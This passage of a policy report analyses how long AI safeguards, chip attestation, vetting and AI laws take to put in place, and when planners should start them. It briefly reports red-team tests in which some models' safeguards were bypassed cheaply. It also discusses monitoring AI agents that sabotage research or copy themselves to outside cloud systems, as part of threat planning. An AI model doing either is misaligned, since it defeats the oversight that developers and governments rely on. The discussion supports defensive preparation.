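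| Software patches | Days to months to write; sometimes years to reach every machine | Hours | Individual cases; activation time is a rough guess |
| DNA synthesis screening | Months for one supplier; years for a whole market | Days | Rough guess |

Misuse classifiers are programs that check users' requests and a model's answers for signs of danger. Developers already know how to build good ones, or equivalent safeguards, but some have not done so. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models in July. Testers found no general way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but they got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The developers of the two weaker models probably needed time only to adopt known methods, not to invent new ones.

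Monitoring a company's own AI agents resembles watching for disloyal employees, and Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. RAND's figure of about a year is borrowed on the basis of this similarity. Monitoring agents may be harder than the analogy suggests, since they work faster than people and in much larger numbers.

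How long a dangerous-capability test takes depends on how much the evaluator wants to know. A set of questions is quick to run but may be inconclusive, as Anthropic found in biology. The company's laboratory trial took too long to keep up with new models. An evaluator can design a trial and recruit participants in advance, so that only the trial itself remains to be run when a model is ready.

Verifying an international agreement may require chips that can prove to an outsider what they are and which software they are running. The SL5 draft calls for the same ability, known as attestation, so states could benefit from chips that developers order for their own security. If neither states nor developers request attestation before tapeout, when a chip's design is finalized for manufacturing, both will have to wait for another generation of chips. Inspectors will still have to deal with all the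 older chips that lack it.

A software patch has to be written and then installed, and the second step can take much longer. RAND notes that Microsoft needed months to properly fix one flaw, ProxyNotShell, even while attackers were using it on a large scale. The intruders who broke into the password company LastPass began by using a flaw on an employee's home computer that could have been patched more than two years earlier. Attackers often start using a flaw within days of the patch's release, so the average installation time is a poor guide to safety.

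In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order and each customer before shipping. One supplier can install the software and train its staff in months. But a determined buyer will go to a supplier that does not screen, so most of the benefit comes only when nearly all suppliers take part, which probably requires legislation.

### Can AI shorten the work?

AI can help most with writing and checking software. Nevo recommends auditing and rewriting the code that AI companies depend on, which can run to billions of lines. AI systems now do much of this work well, but people still have to approve the result. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who must first evaluate them, get approval and coordinate their use across important systems.

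For a whole measure, the benefit depends on how much of the critical path AI can speed up. If it makes a share s of that path k times faster, the lead time falls to

1 − s + s/k

of its former length. When s is a quarter, even instant help leaves three quarters of the wait. The gain can be smaller still if another part then becomes the slowest. In the data-centre example, suppose the site has power and half of the three years for chips is design work. If AI makes that half five times faster, the chips are ready after 1.8 years instead of 3. The building is not ready until 2.5 years, so the centre opens only six months earlier.

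Construction has become faster, but mostly for other reasons. SynMax, a company that sells data on such projects, finds that the typical data centre now takes five months less to build than older planning models assume, partly because of ready-made power units and concrete sections. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI's Colossus 2, the fastest large project in Epoch's data, aimed to reach one gigawatt in 12 months. These gains apply only to the building, so a company that cannot get power still has to wait. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, according to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*. Better software cannot move a buyer up the queue for turbines, but paying more might.

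Chip supply has similar limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. AI may considerably shorten the time it takes to design a new security feature, but the factory still has to make the chips, and customers who want ordinary chips compete for the same production lines.

Reforms have improved vetting, but speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. The US government cut the time its investigations for high-risk posts take from 157 days to 60, again excluding the slowest tenth, according to the Performance Accountability Council. But pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and ClearanceJobs's figures show that the decision after the investigation now takes longer than the investigation itself. AI could search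 records and draft summaries, but a person still has to interview referees and take responsibility for the decision. Most government recruits start work after a preliminary check instead of waiting for full vetting. That is harder to justify for people who will handle the model weights, and the SL5 draft allows it only with extra controls.

AI progress speeds up work on software safeguards, but it also brings the threshold closer. If capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, as much progress now happens during a four-year wait for power as used to happen in eight years. Developers may be able to build classifiers and monitoring at roughly the new pace, but they can get power, chips and vetted staff sooner mainly by ordering or recruiting earlier.

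## How long laws and public institutions take to act

A government that wants to require a safeguard, inspect a developer or shut down a dangerous system usually needs the legal power to do so and people who can use it. Planners can estimate how long it takes to get both as they would for a building, by measuring how long each stage took in real cases. A typical law goes through five stages: someone proposes it, a legislature adopts it, technical bodies write standards for complying with it, an agency hires staff, and enforcement begins. Governments move faster mainly when they skip a stage or complete it in advance.

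### The EU AI Act: five years to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU's member states gave final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. Its provisions apply in phases, according to the law firm CMS. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025.

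The Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), this gave developers time to work with the EU's AI Office on compliance, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Counting from the proposal slightly overstates the delay, because the 2021 text had no specific rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The powers took effect three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

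The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will take longer still. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second date is more than seven years after the proposal.

### How late standards contributed to the postponement

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and harmonised standards supply the detail. A company that follows one can presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the original deadline as April 2025, which would have left companies 16 months to apply the standards. The Commission later moved the deadline to August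 2026, the month the duties were due to begin.

The first standard, on quality management, met the new deadline but missed the original one by more than a year. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Adoption therefore took 38 months, about 1.65 times the planned 23. Other standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that a cybersecurity standard reached public comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, and lists its publication for January 2027.

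The Council's presentation attributes the delay to technical complexity, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also describes disputes over working methods and participation among the hundreds of experts involved. In October 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, decided to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

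Companies could still comply when standards were late, because they may demonstrate compliance in other ways. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that temporary alternatives might fill the gap. But according to the law that postponed the duties, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), alternative guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late too, so having the standards on time would probably not have been enough.

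The new timetable is still tight. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and takes as long as the first one to gain legal effect, companies will have less than eight months to apply it before December.

The postponement took only eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amending law's entry into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Negotiations failed on 29 April and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Legislators can evidently work fast when they face a fixed deadline and are mostly adjusting an existing law, but they have no such deadline when nobody can date the crossing of a capability threshold.

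### Faster cases

California took less than a year to pass SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, and put it into effect. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers describe their own methods, so the law could take effect without technical standards.

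Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months and ended up with a weaker law.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but took longer. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill took 11 weeks and brought the law closer to California's. It cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10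 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York left most of its staffing until the last few months before enforcement. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after the signing and just over three months before enforcement (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration for developers on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Hochul also announced a centre to test advanced models and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The oversight office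 may well receive its first risk assessments before the centre can help check them.

The UK founded its AI institute without passing a law. The government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Because the institute had no legal power to demand access to models, it depended on developers' cooperation.

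A dedicated UK AI law could still be some way off. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first. If Britain finishes negotiating before it starts drafting, the law will take as long as both steps combined. Britain could save time by drafting a bill during the talks and adjusting it to what countries agree.

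Emergency powers are much faster. In March 2020 the UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator used powers it already had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, but more than four months after the first. Emergency powers work best when the danger is obvious, but whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold may be disputed for months.

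### How many model releases pass

Developers keep releasing models while governments work. The table assumes that leading developers replace their best models every four to six months, roughly the pace of 2026. The number of release rounds during a process is its length divided by that interval.

| Process | Period measured | Length | Rounds of model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 11–16 |
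| EU AI Act, standalone high-risk systems | Proposal to planned start | 79 months | 13–20 |
| First EU standard for the Act | Request to legal effect | 41 months | 7–10 |
| EU postponement | Proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 1–2 |
| SB 53 | Introduction to effect | 12 months | 2–3 |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | Introduction to effect | 23 months | 4–6 |
| RAISE Act | Introduction to enforcement | 22 months | 4–6 |
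| UK institute | Announcement to founding | 6 months | 1–2 |
| Coronavirus Act | Introduction to adoption | 6 days | 0 |

The figures for the AI Act show how the same process would compare with today's pace of model releases. Developers released leading models less often in 2021 and 2022.

A government that starts in December 2026 and moves as fast as New York did would begin enforcement around October 2028. The chance of a crossing by then is about 25% on Kokotajlo's forecast and less than 10% on Ord's. At the pace of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, enforcement would begin in early 2032, when the chance would be more than 50% on Kokotajlo's forecast and about 25% on Ord's. On either forecast, a government can considerably reduce the risk of being late by shortening the process.

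### What governments can prepare in advance

The most useful preparation is to complete the slow stages in advance, so that only a short activation time remains. A framework law does this by establishing powers and procedures while leaving some details adjustable. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that number through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power legislators have already granted. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, far less time than passing a new law takes.

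In the EU, delegated powers can change only "non-essential elements" of a law, so any power to halt a dangerous deployment has to be in the law from the start. Delegated powers can also take a while to use. The 2026 amendment gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify where the high-risk duties duplicate existing product rules. The RAISE Act gives New York's financial regulator broad rulemaking authority, but the new office still needs people to write the rules.

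Reporting duties can start early because they do not depend on agreement about what makes a model safe. The RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice also calls for forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. These reports could help officials notice sooner when a model crosses a threshold, if their agency has staff who can interpret them. Governments can sometimes reuse existing systems. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

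A legal power may also depend on technical preparation by companies. A shutdown order achieves little if the developer has no reliable way to shut the system down. Spangler reports that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a bill in the summer of 2026 that would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems.

Governments also need to decide who will use these powers. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out now who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal authority it would need over the cloud companies. In the pilot study, the researchers judged that governments would have to prepare most of the responses in advance to provide them in time. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI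 system required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The ratings are preliminary, but officials can look for such gaps cheaply by rehearsing. In 2026 the UK assigned a team to challenge its National Capabilities Assessment for the first time.

In the UK, the legal powers drafted for pandemic influenza were easier to adapt to COVID-19 than the operational plans were. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this omission made the response ineffective. But officials had also drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and ministers used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act.

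### The costs of speed

The main danger of legislating quickly is writing rules for the wrong technology, but slow drafting does not remove that danger. After more than three years of work on the AI Act, the EU still had to narrow its definition of a safety component because the definition risked treating too many systems as high-risk. It also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, because the duty did not suit every company.

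Before enforcement began, New York amended its law to define a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power. A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded company that builds a powerful model before it earns much revenue.

A review clause requires someone to check periodically whether a law needs updating. The AI Act has one for its list of banned practices, and the 2026 amendment added AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban began to apply in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. In New York, the oversight office will recommend changes to the RAISE Act. A review can identify an outdated rule, but legislators usually still have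 to change it. Drafters can save time by also delegating the power to update details.

Postponing a law gives drafters more time to correct it, but can penalise companies that prepared for the original date and reward those that waited. California also postponed its AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

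Expiry dates suit emergencies better than threshold crossings that may be decades away. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers were due to end after two years, when ministers could reasonably hope that the worst would be over. A two-year AI law passed in January 2027 would expire in January 2029, which on both Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's is probably before anyone would need it. Drafters can instead let the detailed technical rules expire while keeping the underlying powers, reporting duties and agency staff in place.

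## Deciding when to start preparing

A planner who has a forecast and a lead time still has to choose a readiness date, the date by which a measure should work. The start date is then the readiness date minus the lead time. A measure that is ready long before the threshold is crossed wastes money and may slow useful research, while one that is ready afterward leaves a period without protection. The best readiness date balances these two risks, and it falls well before the forecast's median crossing date when being late does more harm than being early.

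### The readiness-date formula

Let h be the cost of each year that the measure stands ready before the crossing, and u the cost of each year of exposure, meaning a year after the crossing without the measure. If R is the readiness date and T the crossing date, the expected cost is

h × E[max(T − R, 0)] + u × E[max(R − T, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all the possible crossing dates.

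Suppose the planner postpones readiness slightly. With probability 1 − F(R) the crossing is still to come, and the delay saves money at the rate h. With probability F(R) it has already happened, and the delay costs u. Postponing pays as long as h(1 − F(R)) is greater than uF(R), so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

F(R) = h / (h + u)

If exposure is nine times as bad as early readiness, the right-hand side is 1/10, and the measure should be ready at the forecast's 10th percentile. The median would set the date only if the two were equally bad. The far end of the forecast doesn't affect the readiness date, which would stay the same if Ord moved his 90th percentile from 2126 to 2060 without changing his 10th.

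The economist Francis Edgeworth used this reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. It is now known as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock when unsold copies are worthless. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result that if the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size, but at different rates for overestimates and underestimates, the best single choice is a quantile of the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies this result to users who choose how much protection to buy, such as electricity grid operators setting their reserves.

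For the running forecasts, the formula gives these readiness dates:

| Yearly cost of exposure, compared with early readiness | F(R) | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | about 2028 | about 2031 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 2027 | about 2029 |

The more expensive exposure is, the less the two forecasts disagree: the gap between them shrinks from eight years to about two.

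To be ready by the 10th-percentile date, a planner should have started a three-year measure in 2024 on Kokotajlo's forecast and in early 2026 on Ord's. Both dates have passed and further delay raises the expected loss, so the planner should start now on either forecast. A six-month measure should start by mid-2027 on Kokotajlo's forecast but can wait until about September 2028 on Ord's. Waiting until then still carries some risk. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

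The cost-loss rule determines whether a measure is worth having. If it is, the formula gives the best date for it.

#### Why the median is tempting

Starting at the median date is a serious mistake for a measure that takes years to prepare. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a measure that takes three years and is begun in 2030 would be ready in 2033, with a 63% chance of being late. Even being ready at the median is too late if a year of exposure is nine times as bad as a year of being ready early, because waiting another year would then do nine times as much expected harm as good.

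People seem to favour the middle of a forecast. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon found in 2000 that people order too close to the average demand, even when costs favour ordering much more or much less. A median can also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his group's previous forecast, so a start date tied to that median would have moved by more than a year.

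#### Estimating the two costs

The inputs h and u are the hardest to estimate, and people who agree about dates can disagree about both. Sarma and colleagues describe how being late could lead to dangerous capabilities being used without safeguards and to hurried, chaotic regulation. Being early could lead to compliance costs that favour large companies, obstacles to open-source development and research that nobody attempts. The harms of being early are easier to overlook, since nobody can count inventions that were never made. Sarma and colleagues also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The formula limits this somewhat, because anyone who wants to act at the 1st percentile has to argue that a year of exposure does 99 times as much harm as a year of early readiness.

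They conclude that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This advice is sound when h is small, as it probably is for a testing laboratory that would be useful anyway. It is weaker for rules that slow a whole industry's research, because h might then be as large as u, and the best date could be the median or later.

A developer bears most of the cost of early readiness (h), but outsiders may bear most of the cost of exposure (u). If exposure costs society nine times as much as early readiness and the developer bears only a ninth of that harm, the developer's own best date is the median. On Ord's forecast, it would plan for 2038, while society would prefer 2029. A developer could choose the later date without being careless or sceptical about AI, so a better forecast would not close the gap, though liability or regulation might.

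#### Allowing for uncertain lead times

A planner who treats the lead time as certain will also get the start date wrong. Suppose a measure is planned to take two years. On Ord's forecast, if being exposed is nine times as bad as being ready early, work should start in March 2027. But if such projects typically take 1.2 times as long as planned, the measure will realistically take 2.4 years, and work should have started in October 2026.

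To allow for the whole range of durations, the planner chooses the start date S so that

P(T ≤ S + L) = h / (h + u),

where L is the uncertain lead time. The left-hand side is the chance that the crossing comes before the work is finished. Planners often estimate T and L separately, but the two are probably linked. Rapid AI progress brings the crossing closer and also makes companies compete harder for power and chips, so the longest queues may come in the futures with the least time.

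### Starting when a crossing is observed

The formula assumes that the planner picks a start date today and keeps to it. A planner who notices a crossing before that date can start immediately, which limits the exposure to one lead time. The question then becomes whether to start today or tomorrow.

Let P be the chance of a crossing within the next lead time, given that none has happened yet. If the crossing does fall within that period, putting off the start by a day adds a day of exposure. If it falls later, the delay saves a day of early readiness. The planner should therefore start once

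P ≥ h / (h + u).

If exposure is nine times as bad, the planner starts when the chance of a crossing within the lead time reaches 10%. For a three-year measure begun at the end of 2026, that chance is about 40% on Kokotajlo's forecast and just over 10% on Ord's, so there is still a case for starting now on either forecast, though a narrow one on Ord's. For a six-month measure, the chance is about 5% on Kokotajlo's forecast and less than 2% on Ord's. Both are below 10% and, at the average rates, will stay there, so the planner can wait for the crossing itself.

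This is safe only if someone notices the crossing promptly, because any delay in noticing adds to the lead time. If the delay is four months, as it may have been for Anthropic with automated research, a measure that takes six months to prepare needs a ten-month window. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of a crossing in that window is about 9% now and 13% after January 2029. These figures are close enough to 10% to make the decision difficult. In this case, faster detection would help the planner more than a better forecast.

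### Irreversible losses

The cost of exposure does not always build up year by year. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights, nobody can make it give them back, and a safeguard that arrives a month later is almost as useless as one that arrives five years later. A better model for such cases is a single loss D, which occurs if the crossing comes before the measure is ready. The expected cost is then

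h × E[max(T − R, 0)] + D × F(R).

Postponing readiness slightly saves h if no crossing has happened yet, but risks D if one happens during the delay. The hazard rate measures exactly that risk. With λ as its symbol, since h is now a cost, the best date satisfies

λ(R) = h / D.

Keeping the measure ready for a year costs h and prevents an expected loss of λD. While the hazard rate λ is rising, the measure should be ready once λD reaches h.

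Suppose readiness costs $50 million a year and the loss would be $1 billion, so the required rate, h/D, is 5% a year. Kokotajlo's forecast already implies a rate of 10–11%, so the measure should be ready as soon as possible. Ord's implies about 3% until 2029 and 6% from then until 2038, so the measure should be ready in 2029. If it takes three years to prepare, work should start now under both forecasts. If readiness instead costs $80 million a year, the required rate rises to 8%. The measure is still justified under Kokotajlo's forecast, but Ord's average rates never reach 8%.

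The rule needs care once the hazard rate starts to fall. On Ord's forecast, the rate averages 2% after 2038, when a year of readiness would cost $50 million and prevent only $20 million of expected losses. A monitoring team could stand down then and still have been worthwhile, because from 2029 to 2038 it would have had an expected cost of about $350 million and prevented about $440 million of expected losses. This reasoning does not cover a measure whose running costs cannot be stopped, which on Ord's forecast might have to run for many decades. If the rate falls from the outset, the equation gives the worst date to be ready instead of the best, and the planner should be ready either immediately or never.

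Many crossings would cause both kinds of harm. The two rules then combine into

λ(R)D + uF(R) / (1 − F(R)) = h,

which gives an earlier date than either rule alone.

#### Where the models fail

The readiness-date formula assumes that every year of exposure is equally harmful. If models keep improving after they cross the threshold, the third year may be much worse than the first, and the measure should be ready earlier than the date the formula gives. The irreversible-loss rule assumes that a late measure prevents no harm. That assumption fits stolen weights better than misuse of a public chatbot, where a late measure still prevents most of the later harm. Both models also assume that each year of early readiness costs the same, although equipment bought ten years early may be obsolete by the time it is needed.

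The preparations can also change the hazard itself. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause in AI development gives researchers time to gain safety knowledge, which lowers every later risk of catastrophe by about the same fraction. Meanwhile, the systems that already exist remain dangerous. A pause reduces the total risk only if

mA > w,

where m is the fraction by which a month's learning cuts later risk, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. If m is 2% and A is 0.3, a month of learning is worth 0.006, so a pause helps only if standing still adds less than about 0.6% a month. The same logic applies to preparation. A monitoring team that learns how AI agents misbehave makes later years safer too, so it should start before the hazard rate reaches h/D.

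### Buying an option

So far the planner has had to prepare completely or not at all. But many measures combine parts that are slow to set up and cheap to maintain with parts that are quick to set up and expensive to run. Paying for the slow parts early lets the planner activate the measure soon after deciding to, without committing to it in advance.

The SL5 Task Force's plan for Security Level 5 is an option of this kind. Developers would prepare the buildings, chips and staff early, and could then activate the full rules within three to six months.

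#### Is the option worth its price?

Suppose a measure takes three years from a standing start, and the long-lead items account for two and a half of them. A developer that does nothing until the crossing is exposed for three years. With the long-lead items in place, it is exposed for six months. The option therefore saves 2.5u if it is ready when the crossing comes. If the chance of that is p, the option is worth a price K when

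p × 2.5u > K.

If exposure costs $400 million a year, the saving is $1 billion, so an option with a 30% chance of being used is worth up to $300 million.

A developer that starts at the end of 2026 will not finish the long-lead items until mid-2029. If the threshold is crossed before then, the work already done still shortens the developer's exposure. A crossing after one year, for example, means that starting early has saved one year of exposure instead of two and a half. Counting these partial savings and assuming the option lasts until the end of 2036, starting now reduces expected exposure by about 1.5 years on Kokotajlo's forecast and 1 year on Ord's. At $400 million per year of exposure, the option is worth about $600 million on Kokotajlo's forecast and $400 million on Ord's.

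The price should include only spending that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose the long-lead items cost $300 million, plus $20 million a year to maintain from mid-2029. That could add up to $450 million by the end of 2036, which would look too expensive on Ord's forecast if all of it were extra spending. But his forecast gives about a 45% chance of a crossing by then, after which the developer would have had to buy the same items anyway. The expected extra cost is 55% of $300 million, or $165 million, plus about $110 million for maintenance. At $275 million, the option is worth buying even on this later forecast, unless interest costs or obsolescence add another $125 million.

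Vaccine factories are a real example of preparing early. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) evaluates a programme that would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population against a new virus within six months. Compared with waiting for a pandemic and then investing as fast as possible, the expected gain is more than $500 billion in present value, even though the paper puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at only about 1%. Acting alone, the United States would gain about $61 billion from its own programme.

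The yearly chance of a crossing is above 1% on both running forecasts, but this does not strengthen the case for an AI option. Pandemics recur, so the same factories could be useful several times, and Glennerster and colleagues could estimate how often pandemics occur from records going back to 1600. An AI option may be used only once, and nobody has comparable data on how much harm it would prevent. The study therefore gives stronger support to the general claim that an option can be worthwhile when the yearly risk is low than to any particular AI option.

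#### When an option is enough

Preparing fully when an option would be enough can be an expensive mistake. Suppose working under the Security Level 5 rules slows a developer's research at a cost of $200 million a year, while exposure still costs $400 million. By the starting rule, the developer should activate the rules once the chance of a crossing within six months reaches 200 / (200 + 400), or 33%. Both running forecasts are far below that, so a developer that activated the rules today would probably pay for years of slower research to avoid six months of exposure.

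An irreversible loss could overturn this conclusion. If spies could take the weights in the first week after a crossing and cause a $5 billion loss, the developer should have the rules running once the hazard rate reaches 200 / 5,000, or 4% a year. Kokotajlo's forecast is already above that, and Ord's passes it around 2029. The long-lead items are still necessary, but the developer has to activate the rules before the crossing rather than in response to it.

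#### Keeping the option usable

Unused preparations tend to decay, partly because their maintenance is easy to cut. In 2023, while governments were still recovering from Covid-19, valuable capacity for making mRNA vaccines was already at risk of closure, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. A secure AI site could lose its value even while it stays open, because vetted staff leave, chips become outdated, and new models may need more computing power than the site can supply.

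The developer can check for decay by rehearsing the activation and timing it. If a drill shows that activation would now take 18 months instead of six, the option saves only 1.5 years of exposure, and its value if the threshold is crossed falls from $1 billion to $600 million. The developer should then multiply the $400 million that repairs would restore by the chance of a crossing while the repaired option lasts, and compare the result with the cost of the repairs.

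## Choosing measures that are useful whether AI arrives early or late

The rules for choosing a start date need a forecast, and the people who have to approve a plan may not agree on one. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to. If one ministry trusts Kokotajlo's dates and another trusts Ord's, they may still be able to agree on a measure that would work acceptably well under either forecast.

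### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify what the failures have in common, and then change the plan so that it fails less often. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of agreeing on a best forecast and then choosing the best response to it. The usual practice can lead to gridlock when people dispute the forecast, and to overconfidence when they accept a wrong one.

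In 2007 RAND researchers used the method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan in 200 possible futures running to 2030, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. Costs rose this much only when three things coincided: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Checking supplies every five years and correcting any large shortfall reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and storage as well, which left 25. Even some ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the plan, because they did not have to agree on how likely a dry future was.

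These counts are not probabilities. If the 25 remaining futures happen to be the likely ones, the improved plan is still a poor one.

### Minimax regret with three measures and three dates

A planner can apply the same idea by hand to a small problem. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. Emergency rules for today's models take effect quickly, but they slow useful research and go out of date. A permanent testing institute takes a little longer to become useful. A programme to train new specialists achieves almost nothing before the 2030s but a great deal afterwards.

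The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice for the same future. If L(c, s) is the total loss from measure c when the crossing comes at date s, including the cost of the measure, then

regret(c, s) = L(c, s) − (the smallest loss that any of the measures gives at date s).

The table shows invented losses in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

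| Measure | Crossing in 2028 | Crossing in 2035 | Crossing in 2050 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 12 (0) | 9 (5) | 10 (9) | 12 | 9 |
| Testing institute | 15 (3) | 5 (1) | 4 (3) | 15 | 3 |
| Training programme | 20 (8) | 4 (0) | 1 (0) | 20 | 8 |

The planner first discards any measure that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. All three survive this step. A very cautious planner would then pick the measure whose largest loss is smallest, which is the emergency rules. But 2028 is the worst date for every measure, so the losses for 2035 and 2050 do not affect the choice. Such choices are often too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar objection in 1951 and proposed minimax regret, which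 means picking the measure whose largest regret is smallest. That measure is the testing institute, although it is not the best choice for any of the three dates.

Researchers use the same rule on much larger problems. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 model structures in the climate literature and measures how each policy would perform if a different model were correct. The rule favoured faster cuts in emissions.

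Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but the planner still has to decide which dates to list. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress that the choice can change markedly with the list of possible futures, and that too short a list can make good options look worthless. If the government leaves out 2028, the training programme beats both alternatives at every remaining date. Suppose it instead adds 2100, when running costs might have raised the institute's loss to 10, compared with 1 for the training programme. The institute's largest regret is then 9, and the training programme is again the best choice under minimax regret. People who disagree about dates may therefore also disagree about which dates to list.

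Ignoring probabilities can also be wasteful. Let the three dates stand for the periods before 2029, from 2029 to 2036, and later. Kokotajlo's forecast gives these periods 28%, 48% and 24%, and Ord's gives them roughly 10%, 35% and 55%. The expected losses, in billions, are then:

| Measure | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Testing institute | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Training programme | 7.8 | 4.0 |

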